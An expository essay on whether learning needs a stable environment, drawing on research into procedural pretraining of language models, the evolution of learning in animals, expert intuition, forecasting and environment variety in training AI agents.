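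The size of the network also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 67,000, 85 million and 708 million parameters on data from Rule 110. The larger ones reached a lower error with less data. The best level of complexity, if there is one, probably varies with model size.

### Automata before text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested whether training a model on automata first helps it learn from real text. Their automata have a 12-by-12 grid and ten possible states per cell, and a small neural network computes each cell's next state from the three-by-three block around it. They set the network's parameters at random and never trained it, so each draw gives a new rule. They measured a sequence's complexity by how far the program gzip could compress it, and in most experiments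 kept only sequences that compressed to more than half their original size.

The language model had to predict these sequences one token, or unit of data, at a time. Every sequence came from a different rule, so the model had to work out the current rule from the grids it had already seen. After 164 million tokens, the researchers kept the model's inner layers, replaced the input and output layers, and trained the whole model on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

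They judged the results by perplexity, where a value of 14 means that the model is as uncertain as if it faced 14 equally likely next tokens. They also gave some models a first stage of nested brackets or of ordinary web text instead of automata, with the same number of tokens. For models with 1.6 billion parameters, the final perplexities were:

| First stage | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
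| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Neural cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text (C4 collection) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

Training on automata first lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. The 6% drop came in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. It also learned up to 1.6 times faster, needing only about 61 billion tokens, including the automata, to match what the model without automata reached in 98 billion. Even when the text-first models had the advantage of 1.6 billion tokens in the first stage and kept their input and output layers, the models trained first on automata had about 5% lower perplexity.

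Lee and colleagues offer two explanations, which they didn't test separately. Early in training, a model that reads text mostly learns shallow local patterns, such as which words often occur together, and automata offer no such shortcuts. Text is also repetitive, while every automaton sequence follows a new rule. This means their experiment changes variety as well as complexity, unlike that of Zhang and colleagues, where each model saw a single rule. The overall statistics of the trained parameters probably don't explain the benefit. Copying only those statistics into a new model lowered its perplexity from 17.83 to 17.77, while the full automaton training lowered it to 16.32.

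The gains on reasoning tests were smaller and less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, the score for four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the score for a single attempt fell from 15.4% to 15.0%. On HumanEval, a programming test, there was no significant improvement over models without a first stage. Nested brackets did almost as well as automata on GSM8K, and the difference was not significant.

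Lee and colleagues also varied the complexity of the automata. The best automata for code were those that gzip compressed to 30–40% of their original size, and the best for web text were those above 50%. The code collection itself compresses to 32% and the web text to between 60% and 70%, so the researchers propose matching the complexity of the artificial data to that of the real data. They say that mathematics also benefits from more complex automata, but they report the comparison only for web text and code, and two collections are weak support for a general principle. Only the code result shows a peak. The most complex group was the best for web text, so the experiment does not show at what point more complexity would start to hurt.

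### Does the kind of structure matter more than the amount?

An automaton and a page of nested brackets may compress equally well and still exercise different skills. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, compared many kinds of data that simple algorithms produce, such as copying, sorting or removing duplicates from a list, closing brackets in the right order, and running Rule 110. They trained very small transformers on one kind each and then on a new task. The recall task presents thirty pairs of symbols and asks for the partner of one of them. In reversed addition, the digits come in the order in which one carries. The scores are average accuracies in per cent over ten runs:

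| First stage | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Brackets of 4 types | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Brackets of 16 types | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 |
| Copying | 18.8 | 54.7 | 42.7 | 19.9 |

Training on brackets of four types made recall nearly perfect but halved accuracy on reversed addition. Rule 110, the Class IV automaton, did not improve recall. It appeared to help with reversed addition, but this is uncertain because results on that task varied widely between runs. No single scale from order to chaos could rank these kinds of data correctly for every task. When the researchers shuffled the best data for each task, the benefit largely disappeared, although each sequence still contained the same symbols.

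They then tried a first stage of this kind on models with 124 million parameters. As few as 2.1 million artificial tokens, 0.3% of the amount of web text that followed, clearly improved the models. Models given a first stage reached the same error as models without one using 55% as much web text or 67% as much code. For mathematics, they needed 86% as much text, after a first stage of 10.4 million artificial tokens.

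Jiang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues agree that artificial data help, but they disagree about which layers of the network carry the benefit. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Lee and colleagues found that attention layers carried most of the benefit, and that keeping the feed-forward layers made results on web text worse. Jiang and colleagues found that keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best for web text, and cut the amount of it a model needed to 42% of the original. The two groups used different artificial data, which may explain the conflict, but nobody has yet identified a single mechanism behind these gains.

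### A test on molecules

Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested artificial data in chemistry, a field further from language, in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*. They trained a network of about 44 million parameters first on artificial data, then on 250,000 molecules written as strings of characters, and finally on a small set of molecules with measured properties. One property was lipophilicity, how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. Training first on reversing sequences cut the error on lipophilicity by 4.8%. Training first on neural cellular automata, from the generator that Lee and colleagues had used, cut it by 0.3%, which is within the variation between runs, and gave no clear benefit on the other two properties.

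This doesn't contradict the results on text, because the automata were smaller, the network was much smaller, and it had to fill in gaps instead of predicting what came next. But it shows that the benefit of training on automata doesn't necessarily extend to a new subject. The automata were also the only one of the five artificial tasks the network never learned to solve. On the most complex automata, its error fell only from 5.52 to 5.19. Perhaps data that are rich in structure for a model of 1.6 billion parameters are close to noise for this network. Friedemann and colleagues could not tell, because they did not know the lowest error any learner could achieve on these automata.

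They did find a peak in the amount of training. A moderate first stage improved results on the other four tasks, but a long one made them worse. In a simplified set-up without the 250,000 molecules, 6,000 steps of practice on brackets of 128 types reduced the error on lipophilicity by 9.6%. After 24,000 steps, when the network closed brackets almost perfectly, the error was 13.3% higher than with no first stage. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two of the three kinds of data they checked, while for sorting, more practice kept helping. A network seems to learn widely useful habits first and then specialise. The zeros at the start of this section are an extreme case, since a model masters them before it has learned anything useful. The gain therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the data.

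The results count against simply matching artificial data to the real data. Some of the artificial tasks imitated the notation for molecules, which uses brackets for side branches, and these gave the network a head start when it began training on molecules. The advantage soon faded, and sequence reversal, which resembles nothing in the notation, ended up ahead. The study is only a partly independent check on procedural pretraining, because Zachary Shinnick worked on both studies.

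### How far do the gains extend?

In all of these experiments on language and code, the models trained first on artificial data and then on real data. In one experiment, the 164 million automaton tokens amounted to less than 2% of the nine billion tokens of web text that followed. Automata contain no words or facts, so the models learned both from the text. Lee and colleagues hope that models will one day learn mostly from artificial data, with a small, carefully chosen body of text to supply meaning. Their results suggest that producing more automaton data will not be enough, because with ten or more states per cell, the benefit was greatest at an intermediate number of tokens.

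It is also unclear whether the gains persist in larger models. Lee and colleagues measured an improvement on educational web text that grew from 4% at 1.6 billion parameters to 6% at 3 billion, although the larger model also had more text. On another collection of web text, their best 400-million-parameter model gained 8.6% and their 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.8%. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the saving in web text shrank from 45% at 124 million parameters to 34% at 1.3 billion, and the saving in code shrank from 33% to 25%. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens, and they may eventually learn from that much text whatever they would have learned from the automata.

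## Does learning need an environment that stays the same?

In the experiments on artificial data, each automaton followed a single rule throughout the data given to the model. An animal's environment may not stay the same, and biologists have long treated learning as an adaptation to change. If the environment never changed, the animal could inherit the right behaviour instead of learning it. But change can also select against learning, as Dunlap and Stephens (2016) point out in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*. If the environment changes from one moment to the next, whatever the animal has learned is already out of date.

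David Stephens had proposed a way out of this puzzle in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991). What matters, he argued, is how fast the world changes compared with the length of a life. As Bergman and Feldman (1994) put it in *On the Evolution of Learning*, he concluded that learning helps with events that change between generations but are regular within one. The two timescales give four combinations:

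| | Steady within a lifetime | Changing unpredictably within a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| **Same from one generation to the next** | Fixed behaviour evolves, because inheritance already supplies the answer | Fixed behaviour evolves, suited to the long-run average, because experience goes out of date |
| **Different from one generation to the next** | Learning evolves | Fixed behaviour evolves for want of anything better, because neither ancestry nor experience is a guide |

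The columns describe two extremes, with other cases in between. According to *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, the faster conditions change within a lifetime, the less an animal gains from using early experience to fix its adult form. If change is slow enough to track, the animal does better by giving recent cues more weight and continually replacing old estimates.

One animal can also occupy several cells of the table at once, since some features of its world are steadier than others. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) reviews what young animals know without having learned it. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen a face approach face-like patterns, with two spots above and one below. But they learn what their mother looks like, by becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they meet. This fits the table, because the layout of a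 face is the same in every generation, whereas the mother's identity differs from brood to brood and stays the same for as long as a chick needs her.

### Fruit flies in designed worlds

Researchers can't measure how steady the environment of a chick's ancestors was, but fruit flies breed fast enough that researchers can set the conditions themselves and watch what evolves. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) showed that learning ability can respond to selection. They gave flies a choice of surfaces for laying eggs, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Flies that still avoided that surface hours after the quinine was gone left more offspring. Over 51 generations, the flies became better at learning to associate a surface with quinine.

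Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, then took apart the idea of change. The *reliability* of experience is how often a fly's own experience points to the right choice. The *fixity* of the best action is how often one and the same choice is right, whatever the fly has experienced. With two options, equal stakes and no cost of learning, the comparison is simple:

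> learning pays if reliability > fixity

Suppose experience points to the better surface 80% of the time. If one surface is better in 60% of cases, a fly that learns is right more often than a fly with an inherited preference for that surface. If that surface is better in 95% of cases, the inherited preference is right more often, even though experience is as reliable as before. And if experience is right only 55% of the time, even an inherited preference that is right 60% of the time does better than learning. The puzzle about change arises because "change" can mean either a drop in fixity, which favours learning, or a drop in reliability, which counts against it.

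Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), contains this experiment and its successor. Populations evolved for 30 generations under different settings of the two quantities, and Dunlap reports that the combination determined whether learning evolved.

The follow-up study concerned what animals learn easily. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers, and biologists usually explain this by the dangers their ancestors met. Dunlap told her university's news service that such explanations had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking" (UMSL (2014)). Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, tested the idea in flies by pairing a bad taste with an odour or a colour and varying how reliable each kind of signal was. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable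 odours learned about odour better than about colour, and flies from populations with reliable colours did the reverse.

A bias toward learning about smells is useful only if smells stay informative. What a given smell means may change from one generation to the next, and a fly can learn the current meaning. The flies could cope with this change because smells remained informative for dozens of generations.

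Evidence from outside the laboratory remains limited. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, call the literature of direct tests "still small" and find that theorists mean different things by "change". The relevant kind of change is also hard to measure in a wild population, so a biologist who sees an animal learning can rarely say which cell of the table describes its ancestors' environment.

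### Evolving learners in a simulation

Researchers can try many patterns of change in a computer model. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated populations of 1,000 foragers, each with a ten-node neural network that predicts the quality of food from a cue such as colour. The cues lie on a circle. Food is best at one point on the circle and gets worse with distance from it, and the best point moves from time to time.

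Each forager lives for 500 time steps and may spend some of them learning. In each learning step, it samples a food item, compares the predicted quality with the true one, and adjusts four connections in its network in proportion to the error. In each remaining step, it chooses among five items and eats the one its network rates highest. Foragers that eat better have more offspring. Offspring inherit, subject to mutation, the number of learning steps, the size of the adjustments, and the network their parent was born with, but not what the parent learned.

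Kozielska and Weissing scored a forager by the quality of its choices relative to the best item on offer, so that perfect choice scores 1 and random choice about 0.41. When what counted as the best item changed greatly in every generation, foragers that could not learn scored no better than chance. When it changed slightly once in a hundred generations, non-learners scored as well as learners, because mutation and selection kept up with the change. They also gathered more food in total, since they spent no time practising. When the length of the learning period could evolve, it settled at around 17 steps in worlds that changed every generation and fell towards zero where change was small and rare.

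Short lives also made learning rarer, because 20 steps of practice take up 40% of a 50-step life but only 4% of a 500-step life. Short-lived foragers tended to evolve away from learning wherever selection alone could keep up with environmental change fairly well.

In this model, change in the environment determined whether learning persisted, but where it did, how often or how far the best point moved had little effect on how long the networks learned. This fits less well with the idea that more change means more learning. The networks seem to have stopped tracking the environment through genetic change and relied entirely on learning, so their inborn predictions stayed much the same while the learned ones changed.

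The simulation does not test the right-hand column of Stephens's table, because the best point never moves during a forager's life. That assumption suits short-lived animals better than long-lived ones. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* makes a similar assumption and notes that a long-lived animal is less likely to experience one stable environment throughout its life. Kozielska and Weissing also had to make 20 learning steps compulsory for the first 10,000 generations, because learning does not help a network with random connections. Their results are therefore better evidence about where learning survives than about how it begins.

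Learning got started less easily when only a narrow range of cues signalled good food, although it was expected to matter most in that case because mistakes would do a lot of harm. Most of the items a forager sampled were nearly worthless, so it learned little from them about where the good food was. A steady environment can therefore be hard to learn if informative cases are scarce.

### Why variety is not enough

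The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with environmental complexity, by which he meant variety in the conditions it faces. On his account, variety makes thinking useful, but the environment must also be regular enough that an animal can observe cues reliably related to the conditions that matter to it.

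Suppose a hawk hunts over a meadow on 30% of days. A vole hears warning calls on 65% of the days with a hawk and 35% of the days without one. After a warning, the chance of a hawk is 44%. If a needless day in the burrow harms the vole as much as a day exposed to the hawk, the vole should ignore the calls and always go out. If exposure is between about 1.3 and 4.3 times as harmful, it should stay in only after a warning. If exposure is more harmful than that, it should ignore the calls and always stay in, because the chance of a hawk is 19% even on a day without a warning.

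Flexible behaviour is worthwhile only between those limits, and better cues widen the range. If the calls were right 90% of the time, heeding them would be worthwhile for any cost ratio from about 0.26 to 21. If they were no better than chance, heeding them would not help at any ratio, however much the number of hawks varied. So Godfrey-Smith's thesis is about the variety of conditions, while the demand for regularity is about how reliable the signs of those conditions are, and an intelligent animal needs both.

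### When can experts trust their intuition?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions quickly. They worked together to identify where they disagreed, and found less disagreement than they expected. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, which are observable signs reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice with feedback to learn them.

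Nurses in intensive care for newborns have both reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, using signs they struggled to describe. Stock pickers and forecasters of distant political events are the standard contrast, because decades of practice cannot teach cues that do not exist. Experts also cannot tell whether their intuitions are reliable by how sure they feel, since people are often confident without good reason.

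Kahneman and Klein distinguish validity from certainty. A good poker player loses many hands, but the odds stay the same and skill shows over time. Their conditions also don't require situations to repeat. No two house fires are alike, but a commander can still learn what a spongy floor or an unusually quiet fire means, as long as those signs mean the same thing at the next fire.

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where people learn the right lessons from feedback, from "wicked" ones, where feedback misleads them. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician known for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease. Many of the patients did fall ill, and each correct diagnosis seemed to confirm his method.

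Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later made the distinction more exact in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015). They compare the setting where a person learns with the setting where the person applies the lesson. An environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches and wicked if it does not. Change over time can break the match, but so can wrong feedback, which can entrench a mistake when the environment is stable. On the physician's ward, the patients, the method and the disease stayed the same for years, and the feedback was wrong throughout.

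### Does a complex model need a stable world?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations, such as chess, where large amounts of data are available. He calls this the *stable-world principle*. Under uncertainty, he says, simple rules that ignore most of the data often do better, because a complex model fits details of the past that will not recur.

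His favourite test case is influenza. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers had tested 50 million search terms and kept 45 whose frequency tracked past flu seasons. In 2009 swine flu arrived outside the usual season, and the system underestimated it. Google revised the model, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

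Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, compared Flu Trends with a rule that needs a single number: take the latest official figure and assume that nothing has changed. They published the result in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022). Lazer and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison over a shorter period, using a model with older official figures and the time of year, and they also tried a combination. The numbers are average absolute errors, in percentage points of all doctor visits:

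| Comparison | Google Flu Trends | Official figures without searches | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsikopoulos and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Lazer and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The one-number rule had about half the error of Flu Trends, which supports the stable-world principle. But the rule also depends on a stable pattern, because it works only if flu levels seldom change much within a week or two. That pattern lasted through the swine flu and every change in what people searched for, while the relation between searches and illness changed.

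The last column of the table is evidence against discarding the complex data. Searches contained information about flu, and they reduced the error when added to an estimate based on the official figures. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) went further in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, with a model that combines searches with recent official figures and recalculates all its weights every week from the last two years of data. It was more accurate than both Flu Trends and the rule of repeating the latest figure. Much of Flu Trends' error therefore came from keeping the same formula for long periods while the world changed.

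Forecasting tournaments test the principle on a wider range of events, such as elections, conflicts and economic figures. They are a fair test of generalisation over time because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores language models and people on the same questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In the institute's October 2025 update, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty, and the best language model scored 0.101. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 28 and 32 percentage points. Extrapolating from the models' progress, the institute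 projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a wide margin of error. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament that mostly attracts human forecasters.

These results show that a model with billions of parameters can apply what it learned from old text to new events. It probably relies on patterns that persist as the news changes, for instance that most bills fail, negotiations overrun, and next month's unemployment rate will be close to this month's. The results would refute Gigerenzer's principle if it meant that complex models are useless in changing domains. But the principle compares complex models with simple rules, and that comparison is harder to test against superforecasters, who are not simple rules.

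### Change that follows a pattern

Such regularities suggest the main reply to the claim that learning needs stability. If change follows a pattern, the pattern is itself a regularity that a learner can learn. *Making predictions in a changing world*, a review of learning in the brain, contrasts the phases of the moon with the location of the television remote control in a family living room. Both keep changing, but we can calculate the moon's phase exactly from the time. The review sets predictable change aside on the ground that it leaves nothing new to learn. This is true for someone who already knows the cycle, but people had to learn the cycle before they could predict the phases.

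Consider a learner that must guess each day which of two doors hides food, in three different worlds. The table gives the share of correct guesses in the long run:

| Strategy | Food never moves | Food switches doors every day | Food switches on a random 10% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the best single door | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose yesterday's door | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Learn whether "same as yesterday" or "opposite of yesterday" works better | 100% | 100% | 90% |

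The second strategy, the flu rule, fails completely in a perfectly regular world. The third strategy succeeds in all three worlds because it learns how the right door changes rather than just which door is right. How far ahead it can predict depends on the kind of change. With daily switches, it can predict the right door for any future date. With random switches, it is right 90% of the time about tomorrow but only 55% of the time about the tenth day from now.

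Joshua Vogelstein and colleagues call this *prospective learning*. In *Prospective Learning: Back to the Future* (2022), they argue that most theories of machine learning are retrospective, because these theories assume that future cases come from the same source as past ones, while animals learn to act in a future that may differ. *Prospective Learning: Learning for a Dynamic Future* (2024), by De Silva, Ramesh, Vogelstein and others, works out the mathematics. The learner returns a sequence of rules, one for each future moment, instead of the single rule it returns in the usual theory, and the measure of success is the average error over that future.

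The standard method, which picks the single rule with the fewest errors on past data, can provably fail even on simple processes, such as one whose labels reverse at every step. If the method also receives the time as an input, it can fit a rule that changes, and its error approaches the lowest achievable. This guarantee requires, roughly, that the sequences of rules the learner considers include good ones for the process, and that the past contains enough information to identify them.

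The reply holds only under those conditions, because a learner that knows how the world changes still needs it to keep changing in the same way. If the food switched doors daily for a year and then began to switch every third day, the third strategy would make mistakes. A cleverer strategy would need some regularity in how the schedules follow one another. Each more general strategy depends on a more general regularity. Hume's question remains, since no amount of past data can prove that the most general regularity will continue. But needing some regularity in how the environment changes is a much weaker requirement than needing the environment to stay the same.

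Lee and colleagues trained language models first on automata, and the models learned under this weaker kind of stability. The rule changed with every sequence, but all the rules came from one family.

In living things, too, the pattern of change matters as well as its amount. In *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) kept three groups of fruit flies for 11 generations. One group lived at a constant 27 °C, one in a regular daily cycle of eight temperatures between 21 and 33 °C, and one at the same eight temperatures in an order that repeated daily but was shuffled every week. Descendants of all three groups were then raised in identical conditions, so that differences between them would reflect evolution. Flies from the regular cycle had evolved better survival, and flies from the shuffled one laid fewer eggs. These two groups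 had spent the same number of hours at each temperature, and they evolved differently because the regular cycle was much more predictable. The experiment measured survival and reproduction, and did not test learning directly.

### Networks that stop learning

A particular learner may fail to learn a changing environment even if that environment is learnable in principle. For artificial neural networks, the best-known difficulty used to be forgetting, where training on a new task erases what the network learned on an old one. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that after enough tasks, a network can also lose the ability to learn new ones.

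In one experiment, researchers trained a network on a long series of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell apart a new pair of object types. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a network that kept its ability to learn would do about as well on the last as on the first. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth, roughly what a network without hidden layers achieves. Over time, many units stopped responding to anything, the connections grew large, and the remaining units became less varied in what they represented.

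One remedy, *continual backpropagation*, regularly resets a very small fraction of the least useful units, giving them new random connections. This restores some of the variety of a new network, and the network kept learning through thousands of tasks. Older techniques that keep connection weights small also helped.

The finding applies to ordinary training methods of the time, on networks much smaller than today's language models, and researchers soon had several other remedies. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), traced the loss to several separate mechanisms. No single fix worked in every case, but normalising the activity of each layer while steadily shrinking the connection weights, both common techniques, was highly effective on a range of artificial tasks. Farias and Jozefiak, in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity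 in Continual Learning* (2024), proposed resetting a unit when its own past activity suggests that it has effectively stopped activating, with a threshold that adapts to each unit.

How much loss of plasticity matters depends on how a system adapts to change. Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before release, and the model then adapts to new circumstances through the text it is given, which causes no loss of plasticity. The problem is more serious for a system that must keep changing its parameters for as long as it runs. A system would have to do this if the "big world hypothesis" is right that a learner is always far smaller than its environment and can never finish learning it.

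## Does variety in training environments make AI systems more capable?

Once developers freeze a system's parameters, its ability to cope with an unfamiliar environment must come mostly from its training. Training in many environments seems the natural way to prepare it, because a behavior that works in only one place will then fail often enough that training replaces it with one that works everywhere.

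Suppose an AI agent has to submit forms on websites, and every form ends with two buttons. On site A, the correct button is always green. The wording also identifies it, but is sometimes ambiguous, so an agent that goes by the wording picks correctly 90% of the time. On site B, the wording is equally informative but the colours are random. The table gives the share of correct choices:

| Rule | Training on A only | Training on A and B equally | New site with random colours |
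|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the green button | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Go by the wording | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Green on A, wording elsewhere | 100% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that trains only on site A has good reason to go by colour, and nothing in its experience shows that the colour cue is specific to that site. Adding site B makes colour alone the worst of the three rules. The mixed rule now works best in training, so the agent may keep using colour on site A, but it also has to learn the wording, which is what helps on a new site.

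An agent could instead memorise a separate shortcut for every site. This takes little effort for two sites but a thousand times as much for two thousand, whereas the wording rule stays the same size however many sites there are.

Adding training sites helps only if the shortcut of choosing the green button fails on some of them. An agent learns no more about buttons from a thousand sites where the correct one is green than from a single such site. If green is correct on a share q of the sites and random on the rest, colour is right in 50 + 50q per cent of cases, so the wording, which is right in 90 per cent, is a better guide only if q is below 0.8.

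*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a real shortcut of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train language models in text-based environments. One of these, a grid world called BabyAI, lists the available actions at every step. After training there, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 10.3 out of 100 in a simulated online shop that provides no such list, down from 28.6 before training. The researchers concluded from the model's transcripts that it had come to depend on the list. That is plausible, but retraining the model in BabyAI without the list would test it more directly.

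### Easy paths and hard paths

In the 2020 essay *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts two hypotheses about how many environments would push a learner to general intelligence. According to the *easy paths hypothesis*, there are many environments where step-by-step training would produce generally intelligent systems that far outperform narrow ones. According to the *hard paths hypothesis*, such environments are rare, and in most environments, even complex ones that combine many separate tasks, training would get stuck at narrow skills because no small change improves on them.

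Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. Chess, Go and StarCraft each seemed to require general intelligence, but each time researchers produced a program that was good at one game. Humans became intelligent in an environment that nobody designed for that purpose, but this is only weak evidence against hard paths. As with the world's regularities, only beings whose environment led to intelligence can ask how common such environments are.

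Ngo also imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years while their bodies stay the same. He expects that most species would still never do advanced mathematics. Many are too solitary to gain much from language, and many lack limbs that could use complex tools.

One commenter objected that environments were not what held AI back, since nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator. Designers can also give a model things that evolution had to discover, such as language. Ngo agreed that GPT-3's success was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought, although he doubted that text alone would teach a model to reason. But GPT-3 is weak evidence against the value of variety, because the text it was trained to predict covered an enormous range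 of subjects, even though prediction was its only task.

A year before Ngo's essay, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed in *AI-GAs* that algorithms should create suitable environments themselves. His "AI-generating algorithm" would design networks, improve how they learn, and generate the environments in which they practise. Clune called generating environments the least studied of these tasks and thought it the hardest. He expected automated design to outperform hand design because learned solutions had already replaced hand-designed ones in fields such as computer vision. He also noted that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, had produced the human mind, though with an unfathomable amount of computation. Ngo's caution about human origins applies here too, since one success does not show how many environments an algorithm would have to try.

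### How many tasks does a learner need?

Experiments on simpler learners had begun to measure how much variety a learner needs to stop memorising. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, sixteen video games whose levels a program generates at random. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new ones. With a few hundred levels, agents typically did much better on familiar levels than on new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. All the levels of a game share its rules, so even this much variety taught an agent to play only that game.

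*Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a threshold in the number of training tasks in a purely mathematical setting. Each task was a linear formula with its own coefficients. The model saw a few noisy examples of inputs and outputs and had to predict the next output. When the training data contained few distinct formulas, the model behaved as if it had memorised them all and was choosing the one that fitted best, so it did badly on new formulas. When the training data contained more than about 16,000 (2^14) formulas, the model solved new ones almost as well as the best possible statistical method. The figure is specific to that experiment, but the result illustrates how a learner can switch from memorising tasks to solving new ones when it trains on enough of them.

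How often each item appears also matters. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models to name handwritten characters. A model could memorise each character's label in its parameters, or read the label off earlier examples in the same sequence, which also works for characters it has never seen. Models learned to use the examples when there were many kinds of character and the data were "bursty", with a character appearing several times in one sequence and then not for a long while, as surnames do in news articles. In most conditions, models that got better at using the examples got worse at remembering labels. Models did both well when character frequencies were skewed roughly like word frequencies in natural languages (a Zipf exponent near 1, so that the tenth most common item is about a tenth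 as frequent as the most common). Training on a few common items and many rare ones can therefore give models a combination of abilities that training on equal amounts of each item would not.

### Language-model agents in many environments

Developers now train language-model agents in large collections of environments, a practice called "environment scaling". *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term for three things: collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules.

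The results of Xi and colleagues show why the distinction matters. When the model with 7 billion parameters practised only the easy tasks in the online shop, WebShop, its score on the hard tasks there rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training carried over much less to environments with different rules:

| Trained in | Gain in that environment (points) | Average change in the other four (points) |
|---|---|---|
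| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in Minecraft) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld (household chores) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain in unfamiliar environments was 3.4 points for this model and 3.3 for one with 3 billion parameters. Some individual effects were much larger. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because both environments reward well-chosen search terms. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, but afterwards it searched for the key details. The benefit also depended on the model, since TextCraft was the best training environment for the larger one but slightly lowered the smaller one's average score in other environments.

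In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of training environments affects a model's performance on new ones. They built 400 reasoning environments by hand, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. In each, a program generates an unlimited supply of problems and checks the answers. They set 50 environments aside for testing and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models did better on the 50 unseen environments when they were trained on more environments. Since even one environment can supply endless problems, the improvement must come from the variety of problems rather than their number.

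The problems also have to be the right difficulty. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. Zeng and colleagues made each environment harder once a model had solved at least 90% of the problems at the environment's current top level. Training on the same 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty gave worse results.

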